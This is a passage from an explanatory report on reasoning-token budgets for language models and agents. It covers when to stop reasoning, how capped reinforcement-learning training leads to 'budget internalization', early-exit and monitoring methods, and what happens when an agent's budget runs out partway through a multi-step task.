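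The rule also allows stopping when more reasoning would help only slightly. In the earlier example, a correct booking saved the school $100 and a wrong one cost it $300, a difference of $400. If the current answer is 90% likely to be right and further reasoning would raise that to 92%, continuing is worth $8 on average. The office should stop if the extra tokens and the wait would cost more than that.

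*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea in training. The model repeatedly generates reasoning, the researchers score and filter it, and the model trains on what remains. For a harness that has to decide during a run whether to stop, the difficult part is estimating how much the answer would improve with more reasoning.

### Comparing the current answer with the final one

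Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show which two probabilities this decision requires. The commitment, π, is the chance that a forced answer would be right now. The verdict, Φ, is the chance that the final answer will be right if the model continues. Stopping improves accuracy when

π > Φ

If continuing also has a cost K, in the same units as accuracy, stopping pays whenever Φ − π is less than K.

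Many early-exit methods train a classifier to predict only whether a run will end correctly. Deciding when to stop also requires an estimate of whether an answer forced now would be right. Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in the first run and 25% in the second. The first should stop and the second should continue, yet even a perfect forecast of the final result would be 50% for both.

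Watching how the forecast changes doesn't help either. A correct forecast already allows for any harm or benefit that further reasoning will bring, so its next change is zero on average. In probability theory, this makes it a martingale:

expected value of Φ at the next step, given everything so far = Φ now

A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that continuing is harmless. The commitment can drift up or down, and the gap π − Φ equals the expected loss in accuracy from continuing.

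Looking only at the current answer can be just as misleading. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where a small DeepSeek model had a correct answer and inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when it continued reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false hint.

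### Why long reasoning can look harmful

Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length often fall at the right-hand end. Many of them average only over the runs still going at each length, and this can produce a decline even when further reasoning is helping. Here is an invented example with ten runs:

| Runs and stopping point | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, forced at 1,000 tokens | 8 of 10 | 80% |
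| The four that will continue, forced at 1,000 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same four, forced at 2,000 | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Of ten runs, six finish just after 1,000 tokens, all with the right answer. Among the other four, one wrong answer becomes right and no right answer becomes wrong. Accuracy over all ten runs therefore rises from 80% to 90%. A graph of only the unfinished runs still shows accuracy falling from 80% to 75%, because it no longer includes the easy questions.

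Zhou and colleagues split the change in such a graph into two parts:

change in accuracy = change among the runs that continue + change in which runs are left

In the example, that is +25 − 30 = −5 points. They applied this to six open models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by 8.3 points. The runs that continued improved by 8.5 points, but losing the finished runs from the group lowered its accuracy by 16.8. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the two effects were +20.0 and −24.4 points.

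The first part was positive in all eleven combinations of model and settings, although in the one test that went up to 16,384 tokens, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These runs stopped naturally or at the cap. Ghosal and colleagues found losses when they added "Wait" to push models past their natural stop, so this analysis doesn't account for those losses.

### How often continuing loses a correct answer

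To measure the harm directly, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, chosen without looking at how the run ended. They restarted the model four times from each point. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and most of the wrong answers came from a few problems.

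Since the current answer was right at every one of these points, continuing could only do harm. A harness doesn't know which answers are right, and it would also lose corrections by stopping on wrong ones. The researchers therefore calculated what an "oracle" could achieve, meaning a rule that knows the correct answer and picks the best moment to stop. Caldarella and colleagues made a similar calculation and got far larger gains:

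| Study | Model and test | Ordinary run | Oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH-500 | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

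The models and tests differ, but some of the contrast probably comes from how often each team forced an answer. Zhou and colleagues did so every 512 tokens, or at most eight times in a 4,096-token run. Caldarella and colleagues did so after every line, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 lines. An oracle gets credit if any of these answers is right, even by luck. Eight independent guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time. Answers forced from neighboring lines are not independent, so luck adds less than this calculation implies, but over hundreds of attempts it could still add a lot.

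Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation. They would expect luck to produce more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier, but they found it in 11% of those and 24% of open-answer questions. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, since the open questions may also have been harder and needed longer traces. No working system could reach the oracle's scores in either study. The smaller estimate seems the safer guide for mathematics, and it suggests that stopping early mainly saves tokens. The oracle in Zhou and colleagues' study used 39% fewer tokens.

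### Confidence as a stopping signal

An early-exit method called DEER forces trial answers during the reasoning and stops once the model is confident enough in one. Hosseini and colleagues compared it with ConfSFT, a training method of their own, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average accuracy, with the change in tokens in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary | DEER | ConfSFT |
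|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 48.7% (−49.8%) | 65.2% (−11.1%) |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 53.1% (−21.3%) | 60.1% (−10.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 49.8% (−55.0%) | 69.5% (−19.2%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 69.9% (−2.5%) | 70.8% (−11.1%) |

The early-stopping rule DEER saved about half the tokens on two models but lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points. The loss was largest on code, where Qwen3-4B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 93.3% to 50.8%. On gpt-oss-20b, DEER hardly ever stopped a mathematics or science run, so the same method can stop one model too soon and almost never stop another.

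A model's confidence in its current answer gives little direct evidence of whether it is about to correct that answer. In the Nemotron traces, continuing to reason when confidence was high brought only a small benefit on average, but an average can mask the runs in which the model was confidently wrong. Some low-effort runs also gave wrong answers with near-certainty.

### Waiting for the answer to settle

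Another approach is to stop when the forced answer stays the same for several checks in a row. In the school bus example, the answer could be "$900" both before and after the sentence about the ten pupils, and a rule requiring two matching answers would stop just before the correction.

Stopping models once their answers seemed settled lowered accuracy in tests. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped image models after five unchanged answers, the average trace shrank from 17.2 lines to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after only two unchanged answers cut the trace to 5.1 lines and accuracy to 63.2%. Harmful overthinking became more common under both rules. Accuracy fell further in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, where an agreement rule saved 42% of the tokens but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

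Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions of published stopping rules on that model, including fixed cutoffs, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The versions that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy. A developer who cares mainly about cost might accept the smallest of these losses, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the choice of rule and threshold.

### Training the model to stop by itself

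A model can learn when to stop reasoning through training, so the harness doesn't have to monitor it. *Settle* (2026) does this using the model's existing end-of-thinking marker. The researchers first check answers along recorded reasoning traces to find where they become stable, then train the model to produce the marker at those points and to keep reasoning before them. They use the point where the answer becomes stable rather than the first correct answer, because a correct answer may appear briefly by chance. A model can also settle on a wrong answer, and this method would teach it to stop there too.

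ConfSFT trains a model only to predict its own confidence at intermediate points, using 600 competition problems. The model's reasoning becomes shorter even though it is never told to stop or be brief. As the table shows, ConfSFT saved far fewer tokens than DEER on three of the four models and more on gpt-oss-20b, and its changes in accuracy were not statistically significant. The savings also occurred in science and programming, which the training didn't include.

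Not every learned signal for stopping early works. Zhou and colleagues trained a "drift alarm" to detect when further reasoning was making the answer worse. It saved less than a tenth of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 3.7 for the larger. Useful stopping points were rare and confined to a few problems, so they were hard to learn and offered little benefit.

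### Giving up on a problem that is too hard

A harness may also stop the model because it is unlikely ever to reach a right answer. A forecast of the probability that the final answer will be right, Φ, is useful for this decision. Continuing can't improve accuracy by more than Φ, so if Φ is close to zero, stopping sacrifices little accuracy, whatever the current answer is.

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of failure in four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on competition mathematics. One sign was a reasoning trace in which phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure" outweighed confident ones. Every such trace ended in a wrong answer. Mostly confident wording was a less reliable sign of success, with 80% to 98% of those answers right.

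The other sign was the model's internal activity at the last token of the question, before any reasoning. Simple classifiers used it to predict with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve the question. When either monitor predicted failure, the harness had the model outline a possible approach in a few steps.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, using a monitor reduced token use by 17% to 94% on the questions the models got wrong, depending on the model and monitor. Overall accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. Simply instructing the models to abstain on questions beyond their ability saved less than 5%.

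As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the classifiers may partly be detecting hard questions rather than the limits of a particular model. Their predictions also apply to a fixed setup. A problem that a model can't solve with one budget may be solvable with a much larger one, so a monitor trained on short runs could stop the model too early when the budget grows. Both monitors also need access to either the full reasoning or the model's internal activity, which many commercial models don't offer.

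### Coding agents that keep working after their tests pass

A coding agent can run tests on its own work, which gives a harness a more concrete signal than confidence. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They recovered the agent's proposed code change, or patch, after each command and scored it with hidden tests. Because a stopping rule doesn't affect anything before it stops the run, they could calculate from a finished run what the agent would have submitted under each rule, and at what cost.

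Qwen3.6-27B, the study's main model, typically ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, these extra commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of the runs the agent submitted the same patch it had when the tests first passed. In SWE-agent, which has more tools and a review step, the extra commands accounted for 66% of the cost.

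One rule stops a coding agent when its tests pass twice on the same patch. In a preregistered test on 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, this rule cut cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of issues resolved by 1.0 percentage point. Stopping at the first pass saved slightly more, but in other experiments it lowered the share resolved by up to 3.9 points.

The researchers had set a maximum acceptable loss of 2 points and required the whole 95% confidence interval to stay within it. The measured loss was only 1.0 point, but the interval extended past the limit, so the test failed to establish that quality was preserved. An earlier analysis had passed, but its scoring had left out some of the agents' changes and treated certain patches as empty. The result supports a saving of about a fifth, with a quality loss that is probably small but could exceed 2 points.

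To explain why the rule does more harm in some agents than in others, Yang and colleagues break down the change in the share of issues resolved:

change in resolution = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs the rule stops, and u is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have changed its patch later. The net repair, δ, is the number of patches those changes would have fixed minus the number they would have broken, divided by the number of changed patches.

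Across all recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the stopping rule lowered the share of issues resolved by 2.8 percentage points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Patch changes after the stopping point were about equally useful in both (δ = 0.08 and 0.07), but they occurred in 40% of stopped runs in SWE-agent and only 10% in mini-SWE-agent. These figures imply that the rule stopped roughly 88 of every 100 SWE-agent runs. If allowed to continue, about 35 of those would have changed their patch, for a net gain of about three resolved issues.

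For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, so later changes broke more patches than they fixed, and stopping raised resolution by 0.9 points. Four other models' tests passed in at most 6% of runs, so the rule had almost no effect on them. A developer can measure r and u from ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires a reliable way to check the patches. The agent's own tests are not enough, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the rule fired.

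Asking the agent whether it was finished worked badly. At the first passing test, it agreed to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although in most of the others its patch already passed the hidden tests. Telling it to submit once the relevant tests passed saved 8.4%. Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cutting each one off where the rule would have stopped it. Over six training runs, the agent saved an average of 30% on new tasks and lost 1.2 points, but this result also did not establish that quality was preserved. When the researchers placed the stopping points at random, the agent learned to give up and resolved only 2.2% of issues.

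These experiments used open models with reasoning switched off where possible, so the savings may differ for frontier agents that reason between commands. They also suggest that waiting for tests to pass before stopping achieves only part of the possible savings. Stopping each run with perfect hindsight could have cut Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent by 75%. Slightly more than half of that saving would have come from stopping as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded.

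## What does training under a token cap teach a model?

Training under a token cap teaches a model to finish within the cap, which can greatly raise its accuracy at that budget. In small open models, it also removes much of the benefit of reasoning for longer. After training with a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 points higher on competition mathematics at that budget than before training, but 30.2 points lower at 64,000 tokens.

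### How a cap enters training

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem. Developers cap rollout length mainly to save computation. Without some control, rollouts can also keep getting longer unnecessarily. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a trillion-parameter model, reports that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered perfectly.

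The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a truncated attempt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Two short attempts are right and one is wrong. The cap cuts off the other five, three of which would have reached the right answer with more tokens. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes the two right attempts more likely and the other six less likely, discouraging the three promising attempts as strongly as the wrong one. *PAEC* (2026) acknowledges this pressure against long reasoning in its experiments, where a cap of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training.

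If the cap cuts off every attempt at a problem, the model learns nothing from it. *DLER* (2025) found that this happened to a substantial share of problems, even with sixteen attempts at each, and that it biased training toward shorter, easier problems. Its remedy is to discard problems on which all attempts fail or all succeed and draw replacements. This keeps each round of training full of useful examples, but it still excludes the problems that most need long reasoning.

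Some developers give a model a lower reward for running out of tokens than for answering incorrectly. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an overlong response −1 and a wrong answer 0.

### Better at the cap, worse above it

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, measured what such training does to a model at budgets other than the one it trained with. They used GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems called DeepScaleR, with three models, two caps per model and three training runs per cap. They then tested each trained model on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. A run that hit the test limit scored zero. The arrows in this table go from the original model to the trained one, and the largest test budget was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others:

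| Model and training cap | Accuracy at the cap | Accuracy at the largest budget | Average tokens at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4,000 | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.2% | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8,000 | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,320 → 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1,000 | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2,000 | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,850 → 1,900 |
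| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1,000 | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,110 → 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2,000 | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,110 → 1,970 |

All eighteen training runs produced the same reversal. The trained models had far more tokens available at the largest budget but hardly used them, and their accuracy stopped rising soon after the budget passed the training cap. The researchers call this budget internalization.

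Tests can miss the reversal if they stop at too small a token budget. At 16,000 tokens, four times its training cap, the first Qwen model in the table still scored higher than the original, with 47.6% against 38.9%. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 48.2% and the original scored 65.6%.

The original models did badly at small budgets largely because they didn't finish, so the researchers tried forcing answers from the original Qwen model after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, this raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 60.3%, not far below the 67.2% of the model trained with the 4,000-token cap. A developer could therefore get most of the trained model's gain on this benchmark by forcing an answer, without any training. On AIME, forcing reached only 9.4%, compared with 35.9% for the trained model, so training had clearly improved the reasoning itself on those problems.

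The effect also appeared after training on software-generated puzzles instead of mathematics. Qwen3.5-4B gained 31.1 points on AIME at 4,000 tokens and fell 25.0 points behind at 64,000. Nemotron gained almost nothing at its cap and still lost 10.6 points at 16,000.

### Why "Wait" didn't restore the loss

If the trained model had only learned to stop too soon, making it continue should improve its accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap. They prolonged its reasoning with budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens didn't change. Its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench.

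One published trace suggests why. The model had found that the product of two unknowns was 25. After each "Wait", it multiplied the same two equations together again, confirmed 25 and tried to stop. Using the extra tokens to recheck the same solution can't help when the first approach was wrong. The researchers conclude that training both compressed the model's reasoning and made it stop earlier.

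The test shows that a developer can't undo the effect of capped training by simply prolonging the reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to reason at length. Even with the additions, its traces were far shorter than the 27,000 tokens that the original model averaged, and adding "Wait" has had little effect on several models that never trained under a tight cap.

Stating the budget during training didn't help either, because the model stayed brief even when the statement was removed. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 4,000 tokens and a sentence announcing it. Without the sentence, and with 64,000 tokens available, the trained model averaged only 5,600 tokens and scored 52.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original. With the sentence, it scored 38.3%. The announced limit never varied during training, so the model had no examples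 of what to do with a larger one.

### Four ways to treat a truncated rollout

The usual reward scores a truncated rollout as a failure, so Zavidnyi and colleagues tried three alternatives on Qwen3.5-4B with a training cap of 8,000 tokens.

**Leaving out truncated rollouts** means they have no effect on the model. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a zero reward would penalize correct tokens that came before the cutoff.

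**A graded penalty** starts shortly before the cap, so answers begin to lose reward before they reach it. The penalty comes from DAPO, a training method with the same name as the problem collection mentioned earlier. In this experiment, it grew from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens. A right answer that finished 128 tokens before the cap would lose 384/512, or 0.75, and earn 0.25 instead of 1.

**Forcing an answer** means giving a truncated rollout up to 120 extra tokens to answer. The rollout earns the full reward if the answer is right.

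The table shows AIME accuracy at four test budgets. In the last two rows, truncated rollouts still score zero, but something else about the training is different.

| Training | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Score it zero | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Leave it out | 38.3% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Graded penalty | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
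| Force an answer | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Zero, but stay close to the original model | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Zero, but train on easier problems | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |

Excluding truncated rollouts from training, rather than scoring them zero, lowered the model's score by 12 points at the cap and raised it by only 3 at 64,000 tokens. The gain was probably small because every success the model can learn from still fits under the cap. The graded penalty did worse than the zero score at all four budgets. Each treatment had only one training run and the scores' margins of error reach 11 points, so the order of these three at 64,000 tokens is uncertain. All three scored clearly below the original model.

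Forcing an answer from cut-off traces during training kept nearly all of the original model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but the gain at 8,000 disappeared. A cut-off trace can now earn the reward, so training no longer pushes the model to finish. However, the tests at 8,000 tokens didn't force answers, which puts a model trained this way at a disadvantage. Chen and Li forced answers in both training and testing, and their training did produce more right answers under the cap. Forcing answers in training may therefore suit a harness that also forces them in use.

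The last two rows look like the best compromises. One adds a strong penalty for drifting from the original model's behavior. The other uses GSM8K, where the cap would have cut off 24% of the original model's responses, compared with 79% on DeepScaleR. Both beat the original model at every budget shown up to 32,000 tokens and lost 7 to 9 points at 64,000, but their gains at the cap itself were much smaller.

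Leaving out truncated rollouts can have different effects in other settings. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained coding models, leaving them all out made responses grow faster toward the maximum length, and performance peaked early and then declined. Training was steadier and ended with better results when the researchers left out only the truncated rollouts that didn't repeat themselves. Repetitive ones still counted against the model, which is reasonable because more tokens probably wouldn't have helped.

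### Artificially cut traces and naturally short ones

To test whether reinforcement learning was the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate its own correct reasoning traces, using a different set of traces in each of two runs. The traces in the first set had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. For the second set, the researchers cut longer traces at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the traces that gave a correct one. Both runs had the same number of training steps.

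At 64,000 tokens, the model trained on naturally short traces scored 83.0%, slightly above the original's 78.8%, while the one trained on cut traces scored 40.4%. At 8,000 tokens the order was reversed, with the model trained on cut traces scoring 18.5%, the original 9.2%, and the model trained on naturally short traces 7.8%.

So short examples alone don't teach a model to stop early. A model that imitates cut traces learns to answer from an arbitrary point, perhaps halfway through a calculation, whereas naturally short traces end because the work is done. The cutting may not explain the whole gap, though. Traces that run past 4,000 tokens tend to come from harder problems, so the two sets probably also differed in difficulty.

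### Shortening reasoning on purpose

Many developers use a cap to shorten a model's reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adopts a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and the response stays within a fixed length. It cites earlier evidence that this simple rule can match much more complex ones.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, try to remove tokens more selectively. They compare each token's log probability with the average for the same response, and treat high-scoring stretches of ten tokens as the core of the reasoning. Once a response exceeds a length limit, training discourages only the tokens outside these stretches. In one trace, an early "Wait" scored above average and led the model to discover a misreading. A much later "Wait" scored far below average and led the model to use 700 tokens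 revisiting a step it had already confirmed.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in two versions of this method and compared them with simply cutting off the original model. The accuracy figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Token limit in the test | Average tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% |
| Original, cut off | 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% |
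| Trained, first version | 8,192 | 1,886 | 61.0% |
| Trained, second version | 8,192 | 2,026 | 62.3% |

The trained models used about 2,000 tokens on average and were roughly twice as accurate as the original model cut off at 2,048. Training can clearly shorten reasoning with much less damage than truncation, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The trained models could use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, and both averaged more than 2,048 on AIME. The cutoff also stopped 93.3% of the original model's runs, and those runs ended without a forced answer. Finally, a test at 8,192 tokens can't rule out a loss at larger budgets, as the Qwen results above show.

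Zeng and colleagues also tried training models to imitate traces that they had compressed afterward, but this failed. The compression could remove useful self-corrections along with the detours, leaving later steps dependent on missing text. Like the experiment with cut traces, this result suggests that a model learns brevity better from complete reasoning than from edited versions.

Another way to limit the damage is to shorten reasoning only on problems the model already solves reliably. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) trims a rollout only if every attempt at that problem was right and this one was unusually long for the group. It then recomputes the trimmed rollout's reward, in case the cut removed something essential.

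### Training for a stated length

A model could instead learn to work within whatever budget it is given. Without such training, stating a token budget in the prompt has little effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that Qwen3-30B-A3B drifted toward its usual length, as the smaller Qwen3-8B did. It used 55% more tokens than requested when asked for 256, and 45% fewer when asked for 1,024.

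L1, a method Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, adds an instruction such as "Think for N tokens" to each training problem and rewards the model for following it. One version trains the model to match the requested length, and another trains it to stay within that length. Zeng and colleagues retested L1 by training Qwen3-0.6B with requested lengths of 100 to 2,048 tokens. In the test, the trained model averaged 4,573 tokens and scored 43.2%, compared with 5,890 tokens and 40.7% for the original model. But the test prompt they describe doesn't request a length, so the result shows how the model behaves by default, not how well it follows a budget.

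*BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into the text as the model writes to signal its remaining budget, much like Anthropic's countdown for agents. After training on these signals, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were 4.9% more accurate on average across the tested budgets and stayed closer to the limits.

### Rewarding the answer at several cut points

When the budget is unknown in advance, the model needs a good answer ready whenever the cut comes. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train for this directly. They let a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reason for up to 8,000 tokens, then cut each trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. At each cut, the model writes four short answers from what it has so far. The reward for a trace is

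reward = Σ Pⱼ × (share of answers that are right at cut j)

where Pⱼ is the weight given to each cut. With equal weights, a trace that supports the right answer from 4,000 tokens onward earns (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. One that gets there only at 8,000 earns 0.25. Ordinary training would give both 1.

The method also gives different parts of a trace different amounts of credit. It compares the rewards from later cuts with the results at earlier cuts and with other attempts at the same problem. In the first trace, the tokens between 2,000 and 4,000 get most of the credit because the answer became correct there. The tokens after 4,000 get little because they only repeat or check the answer.

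This training gives reasoning and answering separate budgets, with up to 128 tokens for each answer. The model can therefore always attempt an answer, even when its reasoning is unfinished, which avoids the coupling tax described earlier. The model also practices answering equally often from all four cuts. Adding only this practice to ordinary training improved average accuracy across the cuts, so part of the benefit comes from learning to answer from unfinished reasoning.

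In tests on five mathematics benchmarks, the full method beat GRPO at all budgets up to 8,000 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across the cuts improved by up to about 5 points. The method also produced shorter reasoning than GRPO. Length penalties did too, but they lowered accuracy and made training unstable. The new method increased training time by less than 10%. The main comparison ends at 8,000 tokens, the largest budget in training, so it doesn't show whether the model can use more tokens.

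*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) extends this approach by rewarding improvement from one cut to the next. A trace whose answer gets worse with more tokens loses reward. This should discourage the switches from right to wrong answers that Caldarella and colleagues observed, although a model may sometimes have to abandon a tentative answer to find a better one.

Moonshot AI also mixed budgets when training Kimi K2.5, a large open model, by alternating between phases with a tight token budget and phases without one. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that training across several budgets might remedy internalization, but they didn't test it.

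### When is a learned limit a defect?

Training a model under a token cap is useful if the tokens it learns to cut were mostly wasted. When allowed 64,000 tokens on LiveCodeBench, the Qwen model trained with a cap of 8,000 scored only 1.0 point below the original, while its average response fell from 38,320 tokens to 8,310. On GPQA Diamond, it lost 2.2 points and used less than half as many tokens. Nemotron, trained with a cap of 2,000, gained 4.0 points on GPQA when allowed 64,000. Training under a cap would therefore suit a service that answers many such questions.

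The same limit is a defect if users expect a larger budget to solve harder problems, such as those on AIME. They might raise the cap from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, see no improvement, and conclude that the problems are too hard for the model, when the original model could have solved many of them.

Testing only on familiar problems can also hide the defect. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics under different token caps. Accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving once the cap reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on less familiar problems kept rising with larger caps. The pattern held when every model could write long answers in the test. A developer who chose the cap from the familiar problems would have set it far too low.

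The size of this effect in frontier models is unknown, since the models in the main study have only four to five billion active parameters. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that training with several effort settings may reduce the problem, because the model then learns when to be brief. A developer can check for the problem by testing the original and trained models on hard problems at several budgets, up to at least eight times the training cap, and recording how many tokens each one uses. If the original uses more tokens and gets more answers right as the budget grows, while the trained model does neither, then the trained model has learned a limit that persists when the cap is raised.

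## What happens when an agent runs out of budget in the middle of a task?

When an agent's budget runs out, its actions stay in place, so it can leave files half edited or records in two places. Whether to stop, continue or undo depends partly on how much work remains, which agents estimate badly. In tests, they usually underestimated what they still needed. Even after using 60% of the budget, they predicted success more than 70% of the time on runs that later failed.

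### A migration stopped after step two

A model that runs out of tokens while answering a question leaves only text behind. The harness can withhold that text, which puts the user roughly back where they started. But an agent that runs out in the middle of a task may already have sent emails, changed records or spent money. If the harness does nothing more, the task stays in whatever state the last action left it.

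The following example is invented for illustration. A gym asks an agent to move its 2,000 members from one billing service to another:

1. The agent copies the members' details to the new service.
2. It activates their subscriptions there.
3. It cancels their subscriptions with the old service.

The budget runs out after step two. Both services now have active subscriptions, and each will charge every member on the next billing day.

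If the harness stops, the gym has until billing day to notice that the old subscriptions haven't been cancelled. If it lets the agent continue, only the cancellations remain, but the agent has to know that the activations went through, because repeating them could give members two subscriptions with the new service. Deactivating the new subscriptions before billing day would undo the activations, but it can't recall a welcome email that the new service has already sent.

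Suppose charging everyone twice would cost the gym $4,000 in refunds, fees and staff time. Continuing costs $2 in tokens and works 95% of the time, so its expected cost is 2 + 0.05 × 4,000 = $202. Undoing costs $1 and works 99% of the time, but repeating the migration later costs another $20. Its expected cost is therefore 1 + 0.01 × 4,000 + 20 = $61. Undoing is cheaper, even though the agent has only one step left. Continuing becomes cheaper once its chance of working exceeds about 98.5%.

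The agent needs tokens to either continue the task or undo it, so it can do neither if the harness lets it use its whole budget. The harness needs to keep a reserve, as it does for a forced answer, or have an undo script that runs without the model. The order of the steps also matters. If the agent had canceled the old subscriptions before activating the new ones, the same cutoff would have left members unbilled for a while, which is easier to fix.

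### When the limit cuts off a tool call

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments. An output cap can cut that text off partway. Suppose the gym's agent is writing a database command to delete the members whose accounts are closed, and the cap cuts it off just after "delete the members". A strict harness rejects the call because the closing quotation mark and bracket are missing, but a lenient one that repairs incomplete text could run the shortened command and delete every member.

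Documented cases of this kind of damage are hard to find. As a simple precaution, the harness should run a call only if the stop reason shows that the model finished writing it. This doesn't help if the call was complete but a time limit stopped the tool partway, say after 900 of the 2,000 cancellations. The agent or the harness then has to check the records to see which ones went through.

### Do agents know how much they still need?

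In May 2026, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can judge their remaining needs during a task. They used GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a cap of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that take several searches to answer, with a cap of 3,500 tokens
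- SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, with a cap of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulation in which the agent manages stock for 24 weeks under limits on money, time and storage space

The researchers recorded each agent working without a budget. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, told the agent how much it had used so far, and asked for low and high estimates of how much more it would need to finish. The agent could also declare the task impossible. Because they asked afterward, the tokens used for estimating didn't count toward the task's total.

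If a run succeeded and R is what it really went on to use, an estimate that contains R scores

score = 1 − (high − low) / R

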